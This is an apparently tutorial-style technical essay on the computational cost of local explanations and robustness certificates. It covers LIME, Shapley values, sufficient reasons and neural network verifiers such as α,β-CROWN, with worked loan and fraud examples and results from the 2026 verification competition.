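# The computational cost of local explanations and robustness certificates at scale

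## Local explanations, robustness certificates and how their cost is counted

A machine-learning model takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns an output such as a price, a risk score, or a yes or no. A local explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. A robustness certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original. People want explanations when a model refuses a loan or flags a payment as fraud. They want certificates because an adversary can often change an accurate image classifier's answer by making an alteration too small to see. Most methods compute a separate explanation or certificate for each input, so a calculation that takes one second for one applicant takes almost twelve days for a million.

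A very small loan model is enough to show what each term means. Suppose a bank looks at income, savings and debt, all in thousands of dollars, and computes

score = income − 2 × max(0, debt − savings)

Therefore, only the debt that exceeds savings counts against an applicant. The bank approves applicants who score 35 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 5 and debt of 20 scores 40 − 2 × 15 = 10, so the bank rejects the application.

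### Three forms of local explanation

The refusal can be explained with a local surrogate, a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the original model near this applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME draws random variations on the input, runs the original model f on each, and fits a linear model g to f's outputs. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the variations z, plus a penalty that keeps g short enough to read. The weight π(z) is larger for variations closer to the original input.

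Varying the refused applicant's figures by a few thousand dollars always leaves debt above savings, where the score is exactly linear, so the surrogate would recover weights of +1 for income, +2 for savings and −2 for debt. Wider variations would include applicants whose savings cover their debts, for whom another dollar of savings does not change the score. The fitted weights would then be a compromise between the two groups, accurate for neither, and fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's, would drop.

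The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on it. Here the players are features, and a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output, taken over all orders in which features could be added. Adding a feature means switching it from a reference value to the applicant's own value. The reference values come from a background set, the data rows that fill in the features an explanation method treats as absent. Write v(S) for the model's average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the background rows supply the rest. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

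φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Let the background set be one approved applicant with an income of 50, savings of 20 and debt of 10. Three features give eight sets, and so eight runs of the model:

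| Features with the refused applicant's values | Income | Savings | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| income | 40 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| savings | 50 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| debt | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| income, savings | 40 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| income, debt | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| savings, debt | 50 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| all three | 40 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

The weights for sets of size 0, 1 and 2 are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. Switching savings changes the score by −10 when it is switched first, by −10 after income, by −30 after debt, and by −30 after both. Its Shapley value is therefore −10/3 − 10/6 − 30/6 − 30/3 = −20. Switching debt changes the score by 0 before savings is switched and by −20 afterwards, which averages to −10. Income contributes −10 in every order. The three values add up to −40, which is the applicant's score of 10 minus the reference score of 50.

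These numbers are exact for this background set, but a different background set would give different numbers. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, give a loan example where this choice changes which feature ranks first. Standard SHAP paired a refused 35-year-old with the life stage "older", a combination that their data rule out, and ranked life stage first with a value of about +0.23. When they allowed only possible combinations, life stage fell to zero and age ranked first. They computed both versions exactly, over every set and every background row, so exact computation does not guarantee that the background set is sensible.

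A sufficient reason is a set of features that, held fixed, forces the same prediction whatever values the other features take in a stated domain. It does not divide credit among the features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) writes the condition as f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for all z, where x_S holds the values of the fixed features and z_rest holds the values of the others. Suppose incomes range from 20 to 60, and savings and debts from 0 to 30. Savings and debt together are then a sufficient reason for the refusal, since even an income of 60 gives only 60 − 30 = 30. Neither is enough alone, because an applicant with no debt, or with savings that cover it, can pass.

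Income accounts for a quarter of the Shapley total here but is not in the sufficient reason. If the domain included incomes of 70, the reason would no longer be sufficient, because 70 − 30 = 40 is an approval. A common complaint about the strict definition is that a small, unusual part of the domain can force an explanation to include nearly every feature. A looser version, which Bassan and colleagues also treat, requires only that the prediction hold with probability at least δ when the free features vary at random.

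### Robustness certificates

The refused applicant might also ask how far the figures would have to move before the answer changed. The certified radius is the distance up to which a robustness certificate holds. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, for a linear classifier, a formula gives this radius directly. It is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w holds the weights, b is a constant and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Near our applicant the weights are 1, 2 and −2, with length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The score is 25 short of approval, so the certified radius is 25/3, or about 8.3 thousand dollars of combined movement. This radius holds despite the kink in the model, because the true score never exceeds the linear one.

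Neural networks have far too many kinks for this. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, define the general task as finding the smallest lead of the predicted class over any rival class anywhere within the stated distance. If that minimum is positive, the prediction is safe. A solver can compute the minimum itself or a guaranteed lower bound, and the bound usually takes much less computation.

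The loan model shows how the method that needs less computation loses precision. If each feature can move by up to r independently of the others, and each takes its best case, the score is at most (40 + r) − 2 × (15 − 2r) = 10 + 5r, which stays below 35 for any r under 5. This bound takes one line of arithmetic and certifies a radius of 5. Between 5 and 8.3, it cannot certify the refusal, although the refusal is secure.

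A method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every case. The one-line bound is sound but incomplete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who ran this year's contest for verification software, describes scoring rules that took both properties into account. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, running out of time earned nothing, and a wrong verdict lost 150 points.

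Local explanations and robustness certificates are closely related. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) search for the largest region around an input in which one explanation keeps its fidelity above a threshold. They note that a robustness certificate is the special case where the explanation is a constant. A sufficient reason is also a kind of certificate, in which some features are fixed and the others can take any value in their domain. The same solvers, sampling techniques and budgets therefore appear in work on both explanations and certificates.

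### The cost model

The unit of cost is the model evaluation, one run of the model on one input (engineers call it a forward pass). For any method that works by querying the model,

total cost = number of inputs × model evaluations per input × cost of one evaluation

In *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021), a description of Amazon's explanation service, SHAP's running time grew with the size of the dataset, from 16 minutes on 1,000 credit records to 90 minutes on 10,000 and 811 minutes on 100,000.

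The number of model evaluations per input depends on the number of features and the size of the background set. Computing an exact Shapley value with d features requires all 2^d sets of features, which is 8 sets for three features, about a million for twenty and over a billion for thirty. Each set requires one evaluation per background row. Sampling reduces the number of sets from 2^d to a number the user chooses. According to *Neural Payoff Machines* (2022), the default in the SHAP software is 2d + 2,048, which is 2,088 sets for twenty features. With 100 background rows, one explanation still takes 208,800 evaluations.

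One evaluation takes more computation in a larger model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image network of the time, took around 10 minutes.

Because the factors multiply, a modest budget can become unaffordable when the model changes. Take 1,000 evaluations per explanation and a million rows, which makes a billion evaluations. For a model that takes 1 millisecond, the job lasts a million seconds, or 11.6 days on one machine. For a model that takes 1 second, it lasts almost 32 years. A thousand machines would bring these down to 17 minutes and 11.6 days, but the bill for machine time stays about the same. (Hardware that processes many inputs in one batch does lower it, and then the third factor is the average cost within a batch.)

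Waiting time is a separate constraint. Even with the 1-millisecond model, each explanation takes a second if the evaluations run one after another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which studied fraud and credit systems, describes production time limits in milliseconds.

The formula fits verification software less well because the software analyzes the model's weights instead of querying the model, so its computational cost per input is better stated as time. For a network with l layers of w neurons each, Li and colleagues give a worst-case complexity of 2^(lw) for complete methods and lw² for bounds like the one-line calculation above. The verification contest capped each set of problems at six hours, enough for 100 questions at 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, a million inputs would take nearly seven years.

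### Four strengths of guarantee

The guarantees these computations provide vary a good deal. An exact guarantee covers one input and has no mathematical probability of error. The radius of 25/3, the eight-row Shapley table and the sufficient reason are examples. Errors can still occur in practice because computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a point very close to the decision boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of how the network runs, and they fixed the software version to make such verdicts at least reproducible.

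A probabilistic per-input guarantee also covers one input, but it has a small, stated probability of failing because the method uses random sampling. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the method must refuse to certify a non-robust input with probability at least 1 − α, where the randomness comes from the method, not from the choice of input. If α is 0.1%, a bank that certifies a million decisions should expect at most 1,000 false certificates, and the risk is no higher than α for any type of applicant.

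An average guarantee bounds the share of failures over many inputs but assures nothing about any single input. It usually comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a safety margin from held-out cases. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over the inputs, from a conditional one, which must hold given the particular input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that a method can meet the average while systematically failing one subgroup and overprotecting another. Suppose a bank accepts a 5% failure rate over a million applicants, a tenth of whom are self-employed. The guarantee would still hold if all 50,000 failures fell on the self-employed, leaving half of them with worthless certificates.

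Many popular explanation methods, including LIME, come with no guarantee. They may still be accurate, and a user can measure their fidelity on test inputs. Good test results are evidence about the method, but they don't guarantee that its next explanation will be faithful.

### When a one-time cost pays

Some methods move the work to the front. An amortised explainer is a network trained once to output explanations directly, without a new computation for each input. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained one that produces estimated Shapley values in a single forward pass. The break-even point is the number of inputs after which the training cost is repaid by cheaper answers:

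m* = C_train / (C_old − C_new)

C_train is the one-time computation for training, and C_old and C_new are the computation per input before and after. The formula applies only when C_new is smaller than C_old. If training takes 100 million evaluations and reduces each explanation from 1,000 evaluations to 1, then m* is about 100,100 inputs. The bank with a million rows would use about a tenth as many evaluations as before, provided it does not need a guarantee for each row.

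Break-even points vary widely in practice. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict certified radii and broke even after about 50,000 to 100,000 queries, compared with a method that uses 10,000 evaluations per certificate. That is close to the number of training images in each of its datasets, which follows from the formula because preparing one training example takes about as much computation as issuing one certificate the old way. The break-even point depends as much on the old method as on the new one. The image explainer in *Learn to Rank* (2026) breaks even after about 1,200 explanations against a slow competitor and about 19,000 against a fast one. For the self-explaining image models in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025), the figure is 1.41 million.

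### Where the positions part

Researchers disagree about how strong a guarantee is worth the computation it requires. Some want a proof for every prediction and count on better solvers to make this practical. Others use the same solvers on explanations, to prove that a set of features is sufficient. A third group prefers to choose or build models whose exact answers take little computation. Researchers who use sampling accept a stated error so that they can fix the amount of computation in advance, even as features and rows multiply. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction from the model's votes on many noisy copies of the input, makes the same trade-off for certificates. Other researchers spread the computation over many inputs, through amortised explainers or explanations that hold across a region. Some of them go further and issue certificates from a single evaluation, with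 a guarantee that holds only on average. People who work on large language models, where one evaluation already takes a lot of computation, mostly defend approximation.

They disagree on two questions. The first is whether worst-case hardness, meaning proofs that some instances are too hard for any known fast algorithm, predicts how much computation explanations and certificates need on the models people use. The second is whether the guarantees are worth that computation, given what the people who receive them can do with them.

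## The case for exact verification of each prediction

Developers of neural network verifiers mostly have in mind systems where one wrong answer can do serious harm. One of their standard tests is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Other tests involve networks that steer a quadrotor drone, predict flows in a power grid or estimate when an aircraft part will wear out. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential in such applications. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write that a network's software "must be proven correct before deployment in safety-critical systems". Collins Aerospace, which supplied the aircraft-part problem, also has a commercial reason to verify networks, because aviation authorities require high-assurance verification before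 they approve a product.

Testing cannot replace proof because the region around an input contains too many points to check. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small color image can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are 3^3072 possible images, a number with more than 1,460 digits. An adversary needs only one that changes the model's prediction, and a million random tests would probably miss it.

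A targeted search is much better than random testing at finding counterexamples. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that shrinks the predicted class's lead fastest, but it can stall where the output is flat. Ladner and colleagues ran a verification contest in 2026 that included a set of 60 problems, some with counterexamples deliberately hidden from this kind of search. The winning tool found 45 valid counterexamples, while a simple tool that relied on gradient descent found none. Verification researchers conclude that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety and that only a proof covering every point in the region is sufficient.

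### Bounding a two-neuron network

Most of the networks in these tests use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). It is inactive when z is negative, and active when z is positive, in which case it passes z on unchanged. The network below has one input x, two such neurons, and an output m, the lead of the predicted class over its only rival:

z₁ = 2x + 1, h₁ = max(0, z₁)

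z₂ = 2x, h₂ = max(0, z₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

The prediction is robust if m stays positive for every x from −1 to 1. It does, because m equals 0.25 for x up to −0.5, rises to 1.25 at x = 0 and stays there. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to use bounds to prove that m stays positive.

Interval bounds are the simplest, and use the same kind of calculation as the one-line bound for the loan model. As x runs from −1 to 1, z₁ runs from −1 to 3 and z₂ from −2 to 2. So h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 2, which gives m ≥ 0 − 2 + 0.25 = −1.75. This bound is negative, so it proves nothing. But h₁ is 0 only when x is −0.5 or less, while h₂ reaches 2 only when x is 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, so it combines two worst cases that can't happen together.

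CROWN, a method from 2018, retains that connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x. For a neuron whose sum ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the second neuron this gives h₂ ≤ 2(2x + 2)/4 = x + 1. The lower line is h ≥ αz, which holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 1 when u is larger than the size of l, and to 0 otherwise. The first neuron ranges from −1 to 3, so α is 1 and h₁ ≥ 2x + 1. Together the two lines give

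m ≥ (2x + 1) − (x + 1) + 0.25 = x + 0.25

The smallest value on the right, at x = −1, is −0.75, which is 1 higher than the interval bound but still negative. In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each layer's neurons with lines until only the original inputs remain. This requires the range of every neuron, which CROWN finds by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

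CROWN's rule for choosing the slope is a quick guess. α-CROWN treats the slope as an adjustable number and improves it by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains a network. With α left free, the bound for our network is

m ≥ α(2x + 1) − (x + 1) + 0.25 = (2α − 1)x + α − 0.75

At α = 1 the worst case is −0.75, as before. Lowering α raises the worst case until α = 0.5, where the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.25 for every x. Lowering α further makes the bound worse again. In a real network, α-CROWN makes this adjustment for every neuron that could be active or inactive, and also uses it to tighten the ranges inside the network. This takes many passes through the network, compared with one for CROWN.

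No choice of slope raises the lower bound in our example above −0.25, because the true output is nonlinear and a linear bound cannot match it exactly. A verifier that relied on this bound alone would have to return "unknown" for a prediction that is secure.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the bend by considering the two states of a neuron separately. Suppose the verifier splits the second neuron. In the inactive case 2x ≤ 0, so x lies between −1 and 0 and h₂ is exactly 0. The lead is then h₁ + 0.25, and since h₁ is never negative, m is at least 0.25. In the active case x lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ is exactly 2x. The first neuron's sum now ranges from 1 to 3, so that neuron must be active too, and

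m = (2x + 1) − 2x + 0.25 = 1.25

Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every x, which completes the proof. The smaller bound, 0.25, is the exact minimum.

A split shortens the range of x when there is only one input, but with thousands of inputs, a condition such as z₂ ≥ 0 cuts a slanted slice off the region. β-CROWN accounts for this by adding the condition to the bound with an adjustable weight, β, which it tunes along with the slopes. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after the slopes (α) and these weights (β).

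If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again on another neuron. Each round can double the number of cases, so k rounds produce up to 2^k. Twenty undecided neurons can produce 1,048,576 cases, and the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network can in theory produce about 2 × 10^90. Such growth is expected for an NP-hard problem, meaning one that no known method solves quickly on every instance.

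Verifiers rarely get near this limit on the problems they solve, because they drop a case as soon as its bound turns positive. A split can also settle other neurons without further splits, as it did in the active case above. Much recent research tries to get more information from each split. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, borrows a technique from logic solvers: when it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records a rule to avoid examining that combination again. The α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which uses splits to cut away parts of the region that are already safe and to tighten the ranges of the remaining neurons. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes the team's estimate that Clip-and-Verify cut problem size and running time by over half on one family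 of control problems.

Graphics processors (GPUs) help because every case requires the same arithmetic on the same weights, and only the recorded neuron states and ranges differ. A verifier can therefore batch thousands of cases and bound them in a single pass. If a GPU can hold 4,096 cases and the verifier never drops one, each of the first twelve rounds of splitting takes one pass, the thirteenth takes two, and the twentieth takes 256. Each doubling of GPU capacity delays this growth by only one round. Better bounds help more than a larger GPU because they can remove whole branches before the verifier explores them.

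Some tools split the input range instead of the neurons. This works best when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### Where mixed-integer programming remains

Before GPU methods took over, a common approach was to hand the entire problem to a general-purpose optimizer. Mixed-integer programming finds the minimum of a linear expression subject to linear constraints, when some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided neuron gets a switch a, which is 0 when the neuron is inactive and 1 when it is active. For the second neuron in the example, the constraints are

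h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 2x, h₂ ≤ 2a, h₂ ≤ 2x + 2(1 − a)

Setting a to 0 forces h₂ to be 0, and setting a to 1 forces it to be 2x, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. The optimizer then branches on the switches itself. To find which branches it can skip, it temporarily lets a take fractional values. The last two constraints then allow h₂ to be as large as x + 1, which is the same upper line that CROWN uses.

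Those constraints use the neuron's range, −2 to 2. With a looser range of −10 to 10 for z₂, the fractional version would have allowed h₂ up to x + 5, and the optimizer would have had to search much more. α,β-CROWN therefore computes tight ranges with α-CROWN before calling the optimizer, which it does only for smaller networks. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can pass individual cases from its own branch and bound to an optimizer. Several of the leading tools need a license for Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, to solve these problems or simpler linear ones.

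### The 2026 competition

The verification community measures its progress in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The organizers ran them all on rented Amazon machines, and each team chose one of three types that cost about the same. One type had 64 processor cores and no GPU, and the other two had fewer cores and a GPU. Ten tools ran on the newer GPU machine. The other three ran without a GPU and finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

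Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Whoever proposes a set of problems chooses its limits. These were 20 seconds for some sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for several medium-sized image classifiers, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu and an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. The limits averaged about 141 seconds across the regular track, which contained the 24 sets that at least half the participants had voted for. Points for correct and incorrect verdicts were added up within each set and rescaled so that the best tool received 100, which meant that large sets counted no more than small ones. When two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to supply a valid counterexample.

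α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. A newcomer called vibecheck solved 3,108. By Ladner and colleagues' count, PyRAT in third place solved 2,679.

These totals include both proofs and counterexamples. The winner's total consisted of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so 59% of the problems ended with a certificate. The community also considers a counterexample a success, because engineers learn of a real failure and can confirm it with one model evaluation. But a customer who wants a certificate for a particular prediction may not consider it a success.

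A set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, all solved by the top two tools, also inflates the overall success rate. Without that set, α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the problems instead of 94%. It solved every problem in 13 of the 24 sets, and 207 of the 209 problems it left unsolved involved networks that process or generate images. The largest group, 77 problems, came from two small vision transformers, which are image networks built from the same kind of layers as language models. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Ladner and colleagues caution that the transformer set is poor at exposing unsound tools, because its designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples.

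The winning team had proposed seven of the 24 sets, which could have favored its methods. Vibecheck's results suggest that any advantage was small. Vibecheck scored at least 94 on six of the seven sets. On the seventh, the transformers, it solved 111 problems and the winner solved 123.

SuperSimple shows how much of this performance depends on branching. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built it as a minimal baseline to find out what a user without specialist skills or much hardware could achieve. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It solved 1,551 problems (46%) without splitting any neurons or using a GPU.

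Nearly two thirds of those were counterexamples. SuperSimple found 1,007 of them, against the winner's 1,182, but it completed only 544 proofs against 1,982. The difference varied greatly from one set to another:

| Problem set | Problems | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| Digit images under realistic distortion | 72 | 53 | 64 |
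| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 194 | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 200 | 0 | 127 |

Simple bounds were already enough for the malware classifiers, so a user would gain almost nothing from a more elaborate verifier. The zero in the last row is less informative than it looks, because that set excludes every image that CROWN alone could certify, and SuperSimple, running without a GPU, may have run out of time before α-CROWN could finish. The other rows give a fair idea of how much a more elaborate verifier helps, although they cannot separate the effect of branching from that of the hardware.

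The contest is a less reliable guide to how long each proof takes. A tool earned the same points for an answer after one second as for one just before the deadline. The organizers also measured each tool's start-up time and did not count it against the time limits. Many of the ACAS Xu proofs took α,β-CROWN about two seconds. At that rate, one machine would need 23 days for a million proofs. Restarting the program for every input would add 5.6 seconds of start-up time per proof and raise the total to 88 days. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future contests, which would be closer to how a company with many predictions to certify would use these tools.

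### Signs of progress

The raw totals from successive contests do not measure progress. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, solving 2,575 problems in the regular track, but that track had 16 sets of problems, compared with 24 in 2026. The points for each verdict, the six-hour budget for a typical set and the choice of machines were the same in both years, but the organizers revised the test for a valid counterexample in 2026. A fair comparison would need the same test and the same problems, and the organizers of both contests say they would like scored sets designed for this purpose.

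ACAS Xu allows a rougher comparison over a longer period. Its properties date from 2017, when verification times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, and researchers have had nine years to tune their tools to these particular networks. Still, problems that once took days now take less than two minutes, and the community relies on this kind of record when it predicts that proofs will reach larger systems.

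Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best-performing tools were converging on GPU-based linear bounds combined with branch and bound, and tools using this approach took the top places in 2026. Other teams should therefore be able to use an improvement to one part of it, such as the choice of which neuron to split.

### A verifier written in two months

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University made vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made mainly by instructing an AI model. The tool combines most of the techniques described above, including optimized slopes, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based branch and bound that its developers call "maybe new". It finished within 66 points of α,β-CROWN, and the organizers found no incorrect verdicts.

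α,β-CROWN builds on at least seven research papers published between 2018 and 2024. Bak's own group also entered an older verifier, nnenum, whose main papers date from 2020 and 2021. It solved 1,378 problems and came eleventh, running without a GPU. Two months of work with an AI agent thus produced a much stronger tool than the group's existing one, and one that nearly matched the best in the field.

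Building a competitive verifier evidently takes much less labor than it used to, at least for people who already know the subject. Bak has worked on verification for years and helps to organize the contest. The developers knew from published papers which methods worked, and they could check each new version automatically on thousands of public test problems. Vibecheck is good evidence that AI can reimplement and combine known methods under expert direction. It is weaker evidence that someone without that expertise could do the same, or that AI would have come up with the methods itself.

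Verifying ordinary software is also becoming less laborious. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. If the labor required keeps falling, neural network verifiers could support new types of network sooner, since someone has to program the bounds for each new type of layer.

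Reducing the programming effort does not by itself reduce the compute each proof needs. Vibecheck used the same type of GPU machine as the winner, also needed Gurobi, and had the same time limits. It left 265 problems unsolved, 243 of them in the image sets where α,β-CROWN also had most of its failures.

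## The case for explanations proved by a verifier

A verifier that can certify a prediction can also help explain it. João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and Adnan Darwiche developed this approach, known as formal explainability, for simpler models, and Guy Katz, Shahaf Bassan and others have extended it to neural networks. They argue that an explanation without a proof can mislead the people who rely on it, and that an explanation should be a minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that guarantees the prediction stays the same, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed.

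*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a dermatology model. Its explanation for a diagnosis might list only the patient's skin lesions, even though patients with similar lesions but a different skin tone receive different diagnoses. That explanation would be wrong and would hide a bias. A verifier would expose the error by finding that changing the skin tone changes the diagnosis.

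Tests on image classifiers suggest that unproved explanations often fail in this way. Anchors, a 2018 method from the developers of LIME, samples variations of an input to find features that almost always preserve the prediction. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested it in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Only 25%, 3% and 17% of its explanations, respectively, were sufficient, even though the remaining pixels could change only slightly. The test is harsh for Anchors because a single counterexample anywhere in the region counts as a failure, while Anchors aims only to preserve the prediction with high probability.

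### The objection to Shapley values

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. It proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

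A simple fraud rule has the same property. Suppose a payment sets off an alarm if it is made online and shows at least one of three warning signs: an unusual amount, a new device or a foreign address. An online payment with none of these signs passes. The absence of all three signs is the only minimal sufficient reason for passing it, because it rules out an alarm whether or not the payment is online. Online status is therefore irrelevant to this decision.

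The Shapley values here use all 16 combinations of the four features as the background set, and the alarm goes off in 7 of them. Learning that the payment is online raises the alarm rate by 7/16 if no other feature is known, by 3/8 if one warning sign is known to be absent, by 1/4 if two are and by 0 if all three are. These four cases are equally likely, so the Shapley value of online status is the average increase, 17/64, or about 0.27. The four Shapley values must add up to −7/16, which leaves −15/64, or about −0.23, for each warning sign, so online status ranks first even though it is irrelevant.

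A defender of Shapley values can reply that these numbers are correct. Online payments do set off more alarms, and the positive sign shows that this feature pushed against the actual outcome. Shapley values divide the difference between an output and the background average among the features, and were never meant to identify what forces a prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects the appeal to the sign, on the grounds that its irrelevant feature plays no role in producing or changing the prediction.

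The two sides are largely answering different questions. An analyst studying what makes payments risky would want to know about online status, but a customer asking why this payment passed would not need to. The objection is therefore strong against reading a Shapley ranking as a list of reasons for a decision, and weaker against using Shapley values to measure average influence.

The proofs also don't show how often such misrankings occur. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counted cases in several datasets where the top-scoring irrelevant feature outscored the lowest-scoring relevant one. Shapley values looked more trustworthy on the parity5+5 dataset, where most features were relevant and the only irrelevant one scored below several of them.

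### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual way to find a minimal sufficient reason is a greedy algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, which trivially forces the prediction. It then frees the features one at a time, calling the verifier each time to check whether the prediction can change. The feature stays free if the verifier proves that it cannot, and the algorithm fixes it again if the verifier finds a counterexample. The features that remain fixed after one pass are the explanation, so an input with d features takes d calls.

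Suppose the loan model has a fourth feature, missed payments, which ranges from 0 to 10, and the bank refuses anyone who has missed three or more. The applicant has missed four, and still has an income of 40, savings of 5 and debt of 20. The other ranges and the passing score of 35 are unchanged.

| Call | Feature freed | Best case for the applicant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments | None missed, score 10 | Refused, so it stays free |
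| 2 | Income | Income of 60, score 30 | Refused, so it stays free |
| 3 | Savings | Savings of 30, score 60 | Approved, so fix it again |
| 4 | Debt | Debt of 0, score 60 | Approved, so fix it again |

The explanation is savings and debt, and it is minimal because freeing either one would allow an approval. The algorithm never has to retest a feature, since freeing others later only creates more ways to change the prediction. Each fixed feature also comes with a counterexample, which may be useful in itself. For example, the third call shows that the applicant would have qualified with an income of 60, savings of 30 and no missed payments.

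However, the four missed payments force the refusal on their own, so they are a smaller sufficient reason than savings and debt. The algorithm would have found this shorter explanation if it had freed income, savings and debt first, because the missed payments would have kept the answer at "refused" through all three calls. To guarantee the smallest reason, a program may have to search an exponential number of minimal ones, so most tools instead start by freeing the features that seem least likely to matter.

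### VeriX and the cost of one call per pixel

VeriX applies the greedy algorithm to image classifiers. To choose the order, it blanks or inverts each pixel separately, measures the effect on the model's confidence, and starts with the pixels that have the least effect. If a verifier call reaches its five-minute limit, VeriX keeps the pixel fixed, so the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

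Wu and colleagues' method, VeriX, took an average of 175 seconds to produce an explanation for MNIST and 854 seconds for GTSRB. The explanations contained an average of 181 of the 784 pixels in a digit and 357 of the 1,024 in a traffic sign. When VeriX checked the pixels in random order, the averages rose to 294 and 384. Anchors took only 13 and 26 seconds, but its explanations were unproved and larger, at 495 and 558 pixels. Most of VeriX's calls to the verifier must have been quick, because 784 calls at the five-minute limit would take 65 hours.

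These explanations cover only small changes. Pixels outside the explanation could change by up to 5% of the brightness range on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB. For one image of a zero, a limit of 1% made every pixel irrelevant, so the explanation was empty. A list of pixels therefore means little unless the reader also knows how much the others could change.

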